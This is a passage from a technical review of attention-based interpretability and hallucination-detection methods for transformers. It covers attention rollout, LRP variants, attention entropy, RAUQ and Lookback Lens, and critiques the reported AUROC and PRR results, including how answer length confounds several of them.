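
If you look only at attention weights, a token's new vector appears to come almost entirely from its context. When the other components are included, more than four-fifths of it comes from the token itself. The pattern held across the other BERT and RoBERTa models tested, although the context's share was 37 percent in the smallest, BERT-tiny.

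These models learn to fill in masked words, but most of their input isn't masked, so it makes sense for them to preserve what is already there. A chatbot has to predict a word it hasn't seen, which might require more mixing. Kobayashi and colleagues did find relatively strong mixing at masked positions in BERT's middle and later layers.

Small amounts of mixing add up over many layers. If a position kept 81 percent of its own content at each of 12 layers, only about 8 percent would remain at the end. That is a rough calculation, since vector lengths don't multiply so neatly, but Brunner and colleagues arrived at a similar figure by another route. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affects each hidden state in BERT-base. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last.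 In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30 percent of positions. (The two methods disagree about the first layer, where gradients suggest much more mixing.)

When a head in a late layer gives a weight of 0.5 to the position of "Paris", half of its attention goes to a vector that began as "Paris" and now carries information from much of the sentence. The context share has the same problem, because a generated token may already carry information from the source, but attention to it counts as attention to generated text. In a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, a source position can also contain information from outside the source.

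A hidden state can still identify the word at its position even when most of its content comes from other positions. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to convert last-layer hidden states back into input vectors. For 93 percent of tokens, the result was closer to the correct input vector than to any other in the sentence.

Attention weights also leave out the effect of feed-forward networks. These networks don't move information between tokens, but they act on vectors that already mix information from several tokens, and they can amplify what came from one token and suppress what came from another. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the length-based measure to these networks and reports that they change the mix of context both in models that fill in masked words and in models that generate text.

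### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace attention in a late layer back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over all heads in a layer, mix in the residual connection and multiply the layers together:

$$R=\hat{A}_L\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1,\qquad \hat{A}_l=\tfrac{1}{2}A_l+\tfrac{1}{2}I$$

A is the table of averaged weights in layer l, with one row for each token that receives information. I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own content. Each row of R adds up to 1 and estimates how much each input token contributed to a final position. The multiplication adds up every route through the layers, so if the last token draws on the second, and in the layer before that the second drew on the first, the first token counts as contributing indirectly to the last.

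The formula gives all heads equal weight and gives the residual connection the same weight as attention. It leaves out the value vectors, output matrices, normalisation and feed-forward networks. The table above suggests that the equal split between attention and the residual connection overstates mixing in BERT-base by a factor of more than two. Rollout also ignores the model's answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to an image classifier, notes that the method estimates each image patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest.

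Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that had to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the prediction. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, which makes sense because each position there still represents its own word.

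Rollout's advantage over raw attention nearly vanished on a more realistic model. "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" compared attention with gradients on 100 film-review sentences for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Attention flow, the paper's alternative to rollout, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow. It reached 0.14 but took much more computation.

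Models that generate text pose a further problem, because the mask prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. Suppose the second token's attention weights in every layer are 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself. After the residual adjustment, these become 0.3 and 0.7. The first token's share is then 0.3 after one layer, 0.51 after two and more than 0.9999 after 32, although its weight in each layer is only 0.6. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can draw on.

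*AtMan* (2023), which introduces a rival explanation method, reports a different distortion. On a generative model that takes images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, perhaps also because of the mask. Rollout's average precision at finding the relevant part of a text passage was 23.1 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for the new method.

Even without a mask, attention rollout can assign practically the same mixture of inputs to every position when a model is deep. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained small transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 health measurements. They compared the rows of the rollout table, which show the mixture of inputs assigned to each position, using a coefficient that is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when at least two rows have no overlap. The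 coefficient fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed.

Much of this probably comes from the repeated averaging rather than from what the models do. If BERT's positions had become that similar, nobody could recover 93 percent of its tokens. Biccari and colleagues also compared rollout with scores that approximate SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The top-six lists overlapped by 50 to 78 percent on average, but across all 72 measurements the rankings were almost unrelated. The researchers use rollout only to describe how attention spreads, not to explain the prediction.

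### The sign and the output layer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived how attention weights relate to other explanations. They chose a model simple enough to analyse exactly, with one attention layer, several heads and a linear output layer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of the other explanation methods was LIME, which deletes random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits a linear formula to them and takes each word's coefficient as its importance.

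For a model with one head and a long text without repeated words, the coefficient of token t is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,W\left(a_tv_t-a'_tv'_t\right)$$

where W is the output layer, v is the value vector, and the primes mark the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. The product a·Wv is what the token adds to the score for "positive". Say a token has a weight of 0.5. If Wv is −2, the token lowers the score by 1, and if Wv is 0, the token adds nothing. Attention is 0.5 either way.

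The same attention weight appears in two terms of the gradient. The first describes how changing the token alters the content it passes on when the weights stay fixed. The second describes how changing the token alters the weights.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than raw attention. Their formulas show that attention weights leave out the sign of a word's contribution and the effect of the output layer. But the model they analyzed has no residual connection or feed-forward network, and they did not test which explanation best predicts the effect of changing the text. They also trained a six-layer classifier and compared its first-layer attention with LIME on one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs. A single review is weak evidence, but Liu and colleagues also found that attention is a better indicator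 of an effect's size than of its direction.

### Holding the weights fixed

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an explanation can improve when it leaves out the gradient term for changes in the attention weights. That term would seem necessary, since deleting a word changes the weights on all the others. The paper studies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. At each attention head, LRP needs a rule for handling the product of attention weights and value vectors.

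AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, gives half of the score to the attention weights and half to the value vectors. It then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Another version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends the whole score through the value vectors. The weights still determine how much of the score each token receives, but CP-LRP ignores how the tokens produced those weights.

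You et al. compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out importance, which they measured by masking each token in turn in a BERT-base model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. On the short sentences of SST, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Rollout's correlations were 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. When they replaced AttnLRP with CP-LRP layer by layer, most of the gain on SST came from the middle and later layers.

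Tokens can still influence the weights. You et al. attribute the gap partly to how AttnLRP approximates the softmax. The approximation describes small changes around the current scores, but removing a word is a large change. The approximation can therefore assign importance to the wrong tokens, and ignoring their effect on the weights may be better than estimating it badly.

Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. In a second test, You and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance and checked how well each ranking separated the tokens that mattered from those that didn't. AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP on SST (0.83 to 0.79) but lower on IMDB (6.36 to 6.75). Leave-one-out scored only 3.14 on IMDB, probably because long reviews are redundant.

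*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) separates the two effects in newer text-generating models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Huang and Chan blank out words at random, with probabilities that depend on the importance scores, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. In one version, the model recomputes its attention for the damaged text. In the other, they freeze the attention weights from the original run, so any change comes mainly from the missing content.

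Their own importance score multiplies each token's value vector by a gradient and by a measure of attention. They measure attention with rescaled query-key scores because they consider the softmax weights too concentrated on a few tokens. The score did well when the test removed the words it rated important, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only the words rated important. Because the score needs gradients for every generated token, a monitor using it would need much more computation than one that weights attention by the length of the value vectors.

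## Attention entropy as a measure of uncertainty

Computing attention entropy requires no source text, so a monitor based on it could cover any question. The hope is that a model puts most of its attention on a few tokens when it is certain which information is relevant and spreads it out when it is uncertain. A version of this idea comes from psycholinguistics. *When Context Misleads* (2026) recounts how Ryu and Lewis compared attention to the way people retrieve words from memory. In this comparison, spread-out attention can be a sign that several words in the context are competing. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, both nouns compete to determine whether the next verb is singular or plural.

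A head can also spread its attention because the task requires many tokens, as when it helps to summarise a document or count the positive reviews in a list. Other heads have low entropy whether or not the model can answer correctly, for example because they always put 95 percent of their weight on an attention sink. Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens get the weight, so it can be low when a head concentrates on the wrong sentence.

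Averaging attention entropy over heads can hide any signal in individual heads. Suppose one head has an entropy of 1 when the answer is right and 3 when it is wrong, and another head does the opposite. Either head would be a perfect monitor, but their average is always 2. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) describes two versions of a monitor called HeadEntropy. One averages entropy over the heads. The other gives each head's entropy separately to a classifier, which can assign weights of opposite sign to heads like these.

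High attention entropy also doesn't show why a model is unsure. Kang and colleagues distinguish a lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce, from ambiguity in the question, which it could not. Attention entropy isn't a substitute for the uncertainty in a model's output either. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between attention entropy and the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Attention entropy could therefore add information about correctness that the output probabilities lack, but the correlation could also be weak if attention entropy had nothing to do with correctness.

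### Divergence from uniform attention

Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's weights are from an even split. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. With n tokens, an even split gives each a weight of 1/n, so

$$D=\sum_i a_i\ln\frac{a_i}{1/n}=\sum_i a_i\ln a_i+\ln n\sum_i a_i=\ln n-H$$

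The last step holds because the weights add up to 1. For the earlier three-token head, with an entropy of 0.83 nats, the divergence is 1.10 − 0.83 = 0.27 nats. When n is fixed, divergence ranks answers in the reverse order of entropy and contains the same information.

The two measures are not equivalent when texts differ in length. An entropy of 2 nats corresponds to a divergence of 4.91 for 1,000 tokens but only 0.30 for 10 tokens, where the head is close to an even split. This correction for length is useful, but it would also make a head that always attends to one token, such as a sink, seem more concentrated as the text grows. The head's entropy is zero at any length, while its divergence rises from 2.30 for 10 tokens to 6.91 for 1,000. Dividing the entropy by ln n would avoid this, because the result always lies between 0 and 1.

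For each head, van Dijk averaged the divergence over the generated tokens. A logistic regression fitted to labelled answers then gave each head a positive or negative weight, with a penalty that set many of the weights to zero. The three models date from 2023 to 2025 and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
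| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from supplied passages) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

Mistral's result for TriviaQA may be a copying error, since its AUROC, accuracy and calibration error are all identical to Llama's.

The scores are high, but they don't support the simple intuition. Wrong answers had more cases of extremely concentrated attention than right ones. Van Dijk suggests that a model may spread its attention when it lacks knowledge and concentrate it on misleading tokens when it is confidently wrong. If errors can go with either high or low entropy, entropy alone can't identify them. The classifier has to learn which of the two predicts an error for each head, and van Dijk accepts that the resulting signal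 is predictive but follows no simple rule.

On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, van Dijk's classifier scored 0.78. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to one question disagree in meaning, scored 0.70. Perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probabilities to the tokens in its answer, scored 0.55. Van Dijk took the last two figures from another paper, and neither method learns from labelled answers. A classifier trained on hidden states is therefore a fairer comparison, though its results also come from another paper. It scored slightly higher than van Dijk's classifier on TriviaQA with Llama (0.850 to 0.835) and lower on TruthfulQA (0.823 to 0.906), where van Dijk used only 272 questions per run.

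Van Dijk places the signal mainly in the middle layers and at names and numbers, but the evidence is thin. With Llama on TriviaQA, removing the middle third of the layers lowered the AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.844, and removing the 50 most influential heads raised it to 0.872. Many heads seem to carry overlapping information. Names made up about 73 percent of the words in the top 1 percent for divergence, but that group contains only about 15 words, and names made up 67 percent of all 1,445 words in the analysis.

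Attention within the question alone, before the model had generated anything, gave an AUROC of 0.767. Van Dijk thinks part of the uncertainty is already present in the prompt. The classifier may instead have learned to recognise the kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong. It may also have used length, because every head's divergence contains the same ln n. The number of tokens in the answer had an AUROC of 0.36 on its own, which van Dijk considers reassuring. But a classifier can reverse the sign, so 0.36 is as informative as 0.64, and longer answers were more often wrong. Length can't account for all of the 0.835, but it may account for some.

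Training on one dataset and testing on another would show how much the classifier depends on such patterns, but van Dijk leaves this test to future work. No head was selected by the classifiers on all four datasets.

### RAUQ: attention to the preceding token

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) proposes RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), a method that needs no labelled answers. For each new token, it uses a single attention weight per head, from that token to the one just before it, instead of entropy.

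In one example, Llama-3.1 8B was asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII. It answered a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. Head 25 in layer 29 gave fairly high weight to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Across many questions, the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token showed a clear difference in that weight between right and wrong answers. Averaging over all heads largely hid the difference, and attention to tokens more than two places back showed almost none.

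Vazhentsev and colleagues conjecture that a hallucinating model relies more on general expectations about what comes next and less on the immediate context. RAUQ does not measure entropy, because the weight on the preceding token can be low whether the rest of the attention is spread out or concentrated on another token.

The method works as follows.

1. The model generates an answer. RAUQ records the attention weights and the probability p of each token.
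2. In each layer of the middle third of the model, it selects the head with the highest average weight from each answer token to the one before. It makes this choice afresh for every answer.
3. It computes a confidence c for each token. The first token's confidence is its probability, and for later tokens

$$c_i=\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

   where a is the selected head's weight on the preceding token.
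4. It averages −ln c over the answer, which gives one uncertainty score per layer.
5. It takes the highest of these scores.

Step 3 uses a recurrence because a model can choose an unlikely token and then continue from it with high probabilities, as if it were correct. Suppose α is 0.2 and an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the attention weight from the second token to the first is 0.7, the second token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. If the weight is 0.1, the confidence is 0.23. The layer's uncertainty score is 0.26 in the first case and 0.78 in the second, although the token probabilities are the same.

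When α is 1, the attention term is zero and RAUQ ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. Vazhentsev and colleagues set α to 0.2 for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, they replaced p with a score based on the entropy of the next-token probabilities and set α to 0.9, which leaves the attention term with a coefficient of only 0.1.

### How much attention adds to RAUQ

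RAUQ was the best method on average across 12 datasets and nine models. The main results come from four 2024 models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, but the tests also covered models from 360 million to 70 billion. The main metric was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when a user discards the most uncertain ones. Discarding answers at random gives a PRR of 0, and a perfect uncertainty score gives 1. For Llama-3.1 8B, the averages over all 12 datasets can be used to separate the effects of RAUQ's components.

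| Score | PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention weights of the selected heads alone | 0.144 |
| RAUQ without attention weights | 0.330 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ without the recurrence | 0.388 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

Most of RAUQ's predictive power comes from the token probabilities. Attention and the recurrence together add 0.043 to perplexity's score. In AUROC, averaged over the four main models and three kinds of task, RAUQ scored 0.716 and perplexity 0.710. Perplexity scored higher on summaries by Qwen-2.5 7B (0.661 to 0.629).

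The drop to 0.330 without attention weights exaggerates their importance. Removing them from the formula amounts to setting them all to 1, so earlier confidence carries over in full, and the result is worse than perplexity. Setting every weight to a constant such as 0.5 would better test whether the differences between tokens matter.

Two other experiments make the "falcon" example less convincing as an explanation. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured each weight relative to the head's recent or running average, which should pick out sudden drops. This helped on some datasets, but the average PRR fell to between 0.289 and 0.366, below that of perplexity. When they instead replaced the attention weights with importance scores computed from gradients, the PRR on seven datasets hardly changed (0.440, compared with 0.444), so whatever attention contributes is available from other signals too.

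RAUQ's clearest advantage is over trained classifiers on unfamiliar tasks. On ten datasets, RAUQ scored 0.432. The best classifier scored 0.538 when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset, but when they trained the classifiers on the other datasets instead, the best one scored 0.279. Van Dijk's classifier might suffer a similar drop. RAUQ adds 0.3 percent to the running time, compared with 450 percent for semantic entropy. Most of the errors it missed on TruthfulQA were common misconceptions, which a model can repeat with high confidence.

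### Errors about the source and about outside facts

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested RAUQ and several variants on six instruction-tuned models, mostly from 2024, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It distinguishes errors about facts a model should have learned in training from errors about the supplied text. To test for the first kind, it used questions that came from Wikipedia or concerned things that don't exist, where the right response is to admit ignorance. For the second kind, it used texts that contradicted known facts, contradicted themselves or didn't contain the answer.

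With all datasets combined, RAUQ's AUROC ranged from 0.768 to 0.800 across the six models, and RAUQ beat semantic entropy on five of them. But semantic entropy was the best method for errors about outside facts. A model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, and semantic entropy measures how much those answers disagree.

When the supplied text causes the error, a model may give the same wrong answer every time. On self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 for Qwen-2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing. Perplexity scored 0.504 and RAUQ 0.709. The best variant, at 0.722, replaced RAUQ's attention weight on the preceding token with the average attention weight over all input tokens. Hajji and colleagues argue that this average measures how much the model relies on the supplied text.

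That explanation is doubtful. A head's weights add up to 1, so the average over 500 input tokens can't exceed 0.002, wherever the attention goes. The second term in RAUQ's formula is then close to zero, and the confidence of every token after the first is close to αp. If the variant treats the first token as RAUQ does, the score is roughly the logarithm of perplexity plus an amount that depends on answer length. With α at 0.1, this amount is zero for a one-token answer, 1.15 for two tokens and 2.07 for ten. Since perplexity did no better than chance on these passages, much of the improvement may come from length.

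The original RAUQ has the same tendency. With a probability of 1 for every token, a constant attention weight of 0.5 and an α of 0.2, the confidence falls from 1 for the first token to 0.6 for the second and 0.44 for the third, then levels off at 0.33. A longer answer therefore scores as less certain even when every token has a probability of 1.

An answer's length can be a strong predictor of hallucination by itself. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, including RAUQ, on three models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked every passage that the source doesn't support. For Llama-2-13B, counting the tokens in an answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 scores. Of its answers, 27 percent of the shortest fifth and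 85 percent of the longest fifth contained a hallucination.

The results of Hajji and colleagues also conflict with the case for selecting heads. Averaging over all heads raised the overall AUROC for five of the six models, though by less than 0.01 each time. The conflict is easier to understand if the method's performance comes mostly from the token probabilities, because the choice of head then matters little.

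Two features of the study favour RAUQ. Hajji and colleagues chose α to maximise AUROC on several of the benchmarks they then reported, while perplexity and semantic entropy had no such setting. They also combined all datasets before computing the overall AUROC, so a score can get a high AUROC by separating the datasets. For Mistral-7B, for example, questions about things that don't exist scored much higher than questions with an answer in the text. Unanswerable questions fell in between, but within that dataset the score separated right from wrong answers less clearly.

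A good result on one dataset is a poor predictor of the result on another. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 scores on each of four datasets. For a given model, the average agreement between these rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

### Choosing which probabilities to count

Token probabilities are harder to use as a measure of uncertainty when a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written out a calculation, it assigns the final number a probability close to 1, even if one of the steps is wrong. The probability of the whole response is also hard to use, because it shrinks with every extra word, including words that have no bearing on the answer.

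*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to choose which tokens count towards an uncertainty estimate. The method, UQAC, works backwards from the answer. It sets the weight on the first token of the prompt to zero, because that token is often an attention sink, and reduces the weights on the ten most recent tokens. It then selects the 16 heads with the lowest entropy, on the assumption that heads with concentrated attention are more informative. From the reasoning, it picks up to three tokens that get the most weight from the answer, then up to three that get the most weight from those, and so on until it reaches the question.

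From this chain, they keep at most ten tokens, the ones whose output scores most resemble those of the answer tokens. They multiply together the probabilities of these tokens and the answer. To allow for other ways of reaching the same answer, they replace one token at a time with any alternative that has a probability above 0.01, recompute the product and add up the results. This gives about seven combinations on average, which the model can process in parallel. They use the total to estimate the model's confidence in its answer.

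On nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024 or early 2025, UQAC ranked answers only moderately well, and worse than the probability of the whole response did. Its average AUROC was 0.613 on GSM8K and 0.695 on MATH, a set of harder problems, compared with 0.667 and 0.790 for response probability. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to length, since wrong solutions tended to be longer and therefore less probable.

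UQAC did better on calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The average gap between the two on MATH was 26 percentage points for UQAC and 50 for the probability of the whole response. Sampling five answers and checking how often they agree reduced the gap to 16 points, with an AUROC of 0.795, but took much more computation.

Li and colleagues also tested UQAC without attention, selecting tokens from the entire response by similarity alone. On three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this lowered the average AUROC by one to two points on each dataset, for example from 0.712 to 0.694 on MATH. The calibration gap grew by 2.6 points on MATH and by less than one point on a set of mixed reasoning tasks, and barely changed on GSM8K.

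## Attention to the source text as a grounding score

When a user supplies a document, a monitor can measure how much of the model's attention goes to that document, instead of how evenly the model spreads its attention. This assumes that a model is more likely to invent something when it draws mostly on its own earlier words.

### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced the best-known detector of this kind. It targets cases where the supplied text contains the right facts and the model still gets them wrong. For each head and each new token, it computes the lookback ratio

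$$\text{LR}=\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{source}}+\bar{a}_{\text{new}}}$$

where the two averages are the attention weight per source token and per token generated so far. A ratio of 0.5 means that the average source token gets as much attention as the average generated one. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this gives 1,024 ratios per token. The detector averages each of them over a stretch of text and passes them to a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the source supports the text.

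To train it, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions using supplied documents. GPT-4o then marked unsupported phrases, finding them in half of the summaries and a third of the answers. Its labels matched human judgments on 97 percent of a small sample of summaries.

The detector transferred well between tasks when it was given the start and end of each marked phrase. It had an AUROC of 0.853 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.820 the other way round. A monitor that runs while the model writes doesn't have these boundaries, and on windows of eight tokens the detector's AUROC fell to 0.66 in both directions. A classifier trained on hidden states from layer 28 transferred about as well with known boundaries (0.836 and 0.847) but worse on windows (0.577 and 0.588).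 Within a single task, however, the hidden-state classifier was better on windows, at 0.95 to 0.97 compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the detector. The attention features seem to transfer better between tasks but to be less accurate on familiar ones.

They also applied the detector to Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads. A linear regression converted the larger model's ratios into estimates of the smaller model's, and the old classifier then worked without retraining. With known boundaries and a new task, it scored 0.735 and 0.782, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the 13B model. The two models belong to the same family, so this is an easier test than transfer to an unrelated model.

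Some heads have negative coefficients in the detector, so it counts a higher ratio of attention to the source in those heads as a sign of hallucination. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that these heads keep the text consistent with itself and so should attend to generated tokens. But when many heads carry overlapping information, a regression can give one of them a negative coefficient just to correct for the others, in which case the sign is weak evidence of what that head does.

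### Choosing among continuations

The same detector can improve a model's output without altering the model's attention. In guided decoding, the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the model keeps the best one and repeats. The detector can't choose between single tokens, because the model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, and all candidates for that token share those weights.

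On XSum, another set of news articles, GPT-4o judged 49.0 percent of Llama-2-7B-Chat's ordinary summaries correct and 58.6 percent of its guided ones. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 71.2 to 74.2 percent, although the detector was trained only on summaries. Hidden-state classifiers that chose among eight candidates in the same way brought no improvement on XSum, so sampling more text doesn't explain the gain there.

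Attention isn't necessary for such gains, though. A text classifier that checks whether a source supports a statement reached 59.0 percent on XSum without access to the model's internals, but its training set had about 731,000 examples instead of 1,000. Guided decoding also needs eight samples at every step, and it can't help when all eight are wrong.

This partly meets the test of intervention, because selecting for a higher score improved the output. But every candidate came from an unmodified model, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone raised the ratio by changing attention itself.

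### How length changes the score

The lookback ratio depends on the lengths of both the source and the generated text because it compares average attention per token. Suppose a source of 900 tokens gets 0.6 of a head's attention and the generated tokens get the other 0.4. With 100 generated tokens, the average weight is 0.00067 per source token and 0.004 per generated token, so the ratio is 0.14. With 10 generated tokens, the average weight per generated token rises to 0.04 and the ratio falls to 0.016, although the source still gets 0.6 of the attention. With 1,800 source tokens and 100 generated tokens, the same split gives a ratio of 0.077.

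The context share also depends on length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens, the share on the 900 source tokens falls from 0.99 after 10 generated tokens to 0.90 after 100, while the lookback ratio stays at 0.5. Length can affect both scores, and which one is steadier depends on how the head behaves. Before the first token is generated, Bar-Shalom and colleagues set the average attention on generated tokens to zero, which makes the ratio 1 in every head, whatever the model is about to write.

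This matters because length alone predicts errors, as Agnimo and colleagues found and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also reports. If a head's context share is constant, its ratio rises throughout the answer. If false phrases also tend to come late, a classifier could use that head to detect how late a phrase comes while appearing to detect a loss of grounding. This might explain some of the negative coefficients in Lookback Lens. Comparing the detector with one that uses only a token's position would help test this explanation.

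### Counting only the passage

Lookback Lens counts the whole prompt as source text, including the question and any general instructions. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, suspected that this makes the method sensitive to the prompt's wording, so they counted only attention to the supplied passage. They summarised each head's attention to the passage in four ways. The simplest, Sum, is the context share. The others are the entropy of the weights on the passage, their similarity to the weights of other heads in the layer, and their distance from the layer's average.

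They tested these on windows of eight tokens, again using GPT-4o's labels and a logistic regression. The table compares the context share with Lookback Lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA contain questions, while CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and XSum contain articles to summarise.

| Training data → test data | Lookback Lens, retrained | Context share, all heads | Context share, selected heads |
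|---|---|---|---|
| NQ → HotpotQA | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| NQ → XSum | 0.643 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| NQ → CNN/DM | 0.681 | 0.697 | 0.710 |
| CNN/DM → XSum | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| CNN/DM → HotpotQA | 0.523 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| CNN/DM → NQ | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

Lookback Lens did barely better than guessing when it was trained on summaries and tested on questions. Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660 for the same transfer, from CNN/DM to NQ, and the drop may be due to the different prompt. Their released classifiers did no better, scoring 0.506 on both sets of questions.

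The last column somewhat overstates performance, because Matys and colleagues chose their method of selecting heads using test-set results. With all heads, the context share does clearly better only in the move from summaries to questions, and it scores 0.06 below Lookback Lens on XSum. No attention statistic was best for every model. The distance from the layer's average did best overall on two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, while the context share did best on Gemma-2 9B.

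On most datasets and models, the typical head gave the passage more attention when the passage supported the output, which is direct evidence for the basic intuition. The pattern doesn't extend to every kind of error, as one would expect when there is no source to consult. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, report that a lookback-style ratio separated true from false output on CNN/DM but not on HaluEval, which they used to study factual errors. But their formula, as written, divides attention to all previous tokens by total attention. In a model that can't attend to later tokens, that equals one minus the weight a token gives itself, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the lookback ratio.

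Matys and colleagues also recognised that the context share falls as an answer grows, so they gave the classifier an extra feature, the percentage of all tokens so far that belong to the passage. The classifier can use this feature to correct for the dilution, but the feature also encodes how far into the answer a token is, which may predict errors by itself.

### Long inputs and rare errors

Lookback Lens performed much worse in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features* (Ogasa and Arase, 2025), where the task was to identify individual hallucinated tokens in RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 labelled responses from six models. The paper's own detector does not use attention to the source. For each output token, it measures how much attention the token gets from later ones, how evenly that attention is distributed, and how evenly the token spreads its own attention. A small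 transformer then labels the tokens, with a final layer that takes neighbouring labels into account because hallucinations usually span several words.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, with attention weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024.

| Task | Average source length in tokens | Lookback Lens | Multi-view detector | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 400 | 20.5 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
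| Descriptions of businesses from structured data | 788 | 0.6 | 55.3 | 50.4 |
| News summaries | 723 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

Results with Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Ogasa and Arase suggest that Lookback Lens struggles with longer sources, which would fit the length arithmetic. But they also found that it had learned to label nearly everything as supported. Only about 3 to 5 percent of the test tokens were hallucinated, and the percentage was lowest for summaries, so the rarity of hallucinations could explain the pattern as well as length does. The scores can also contain information despite an F1 of zero, because a detector can rank hallucinated tokens above most others without scoring any of them above its threshold. In that case, a lower threshold would help.

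The multi-view detector used attention from Llama-3-8B, which didn't write the responses but only read them, together with the prompt and the source. Its attention can't show how the original model came to write a false phrase, yet it helped to find the phrase. An attention-based detector can therefore pass the test of prediction by detecting errors in finished text, without measuring how the model that wrote the text used the source. In summaries, the detector caught 47 percent of the tokens in plainly invented information but only 16 percent of those in plain contradictions of the source.

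### Falling attention in long outputs

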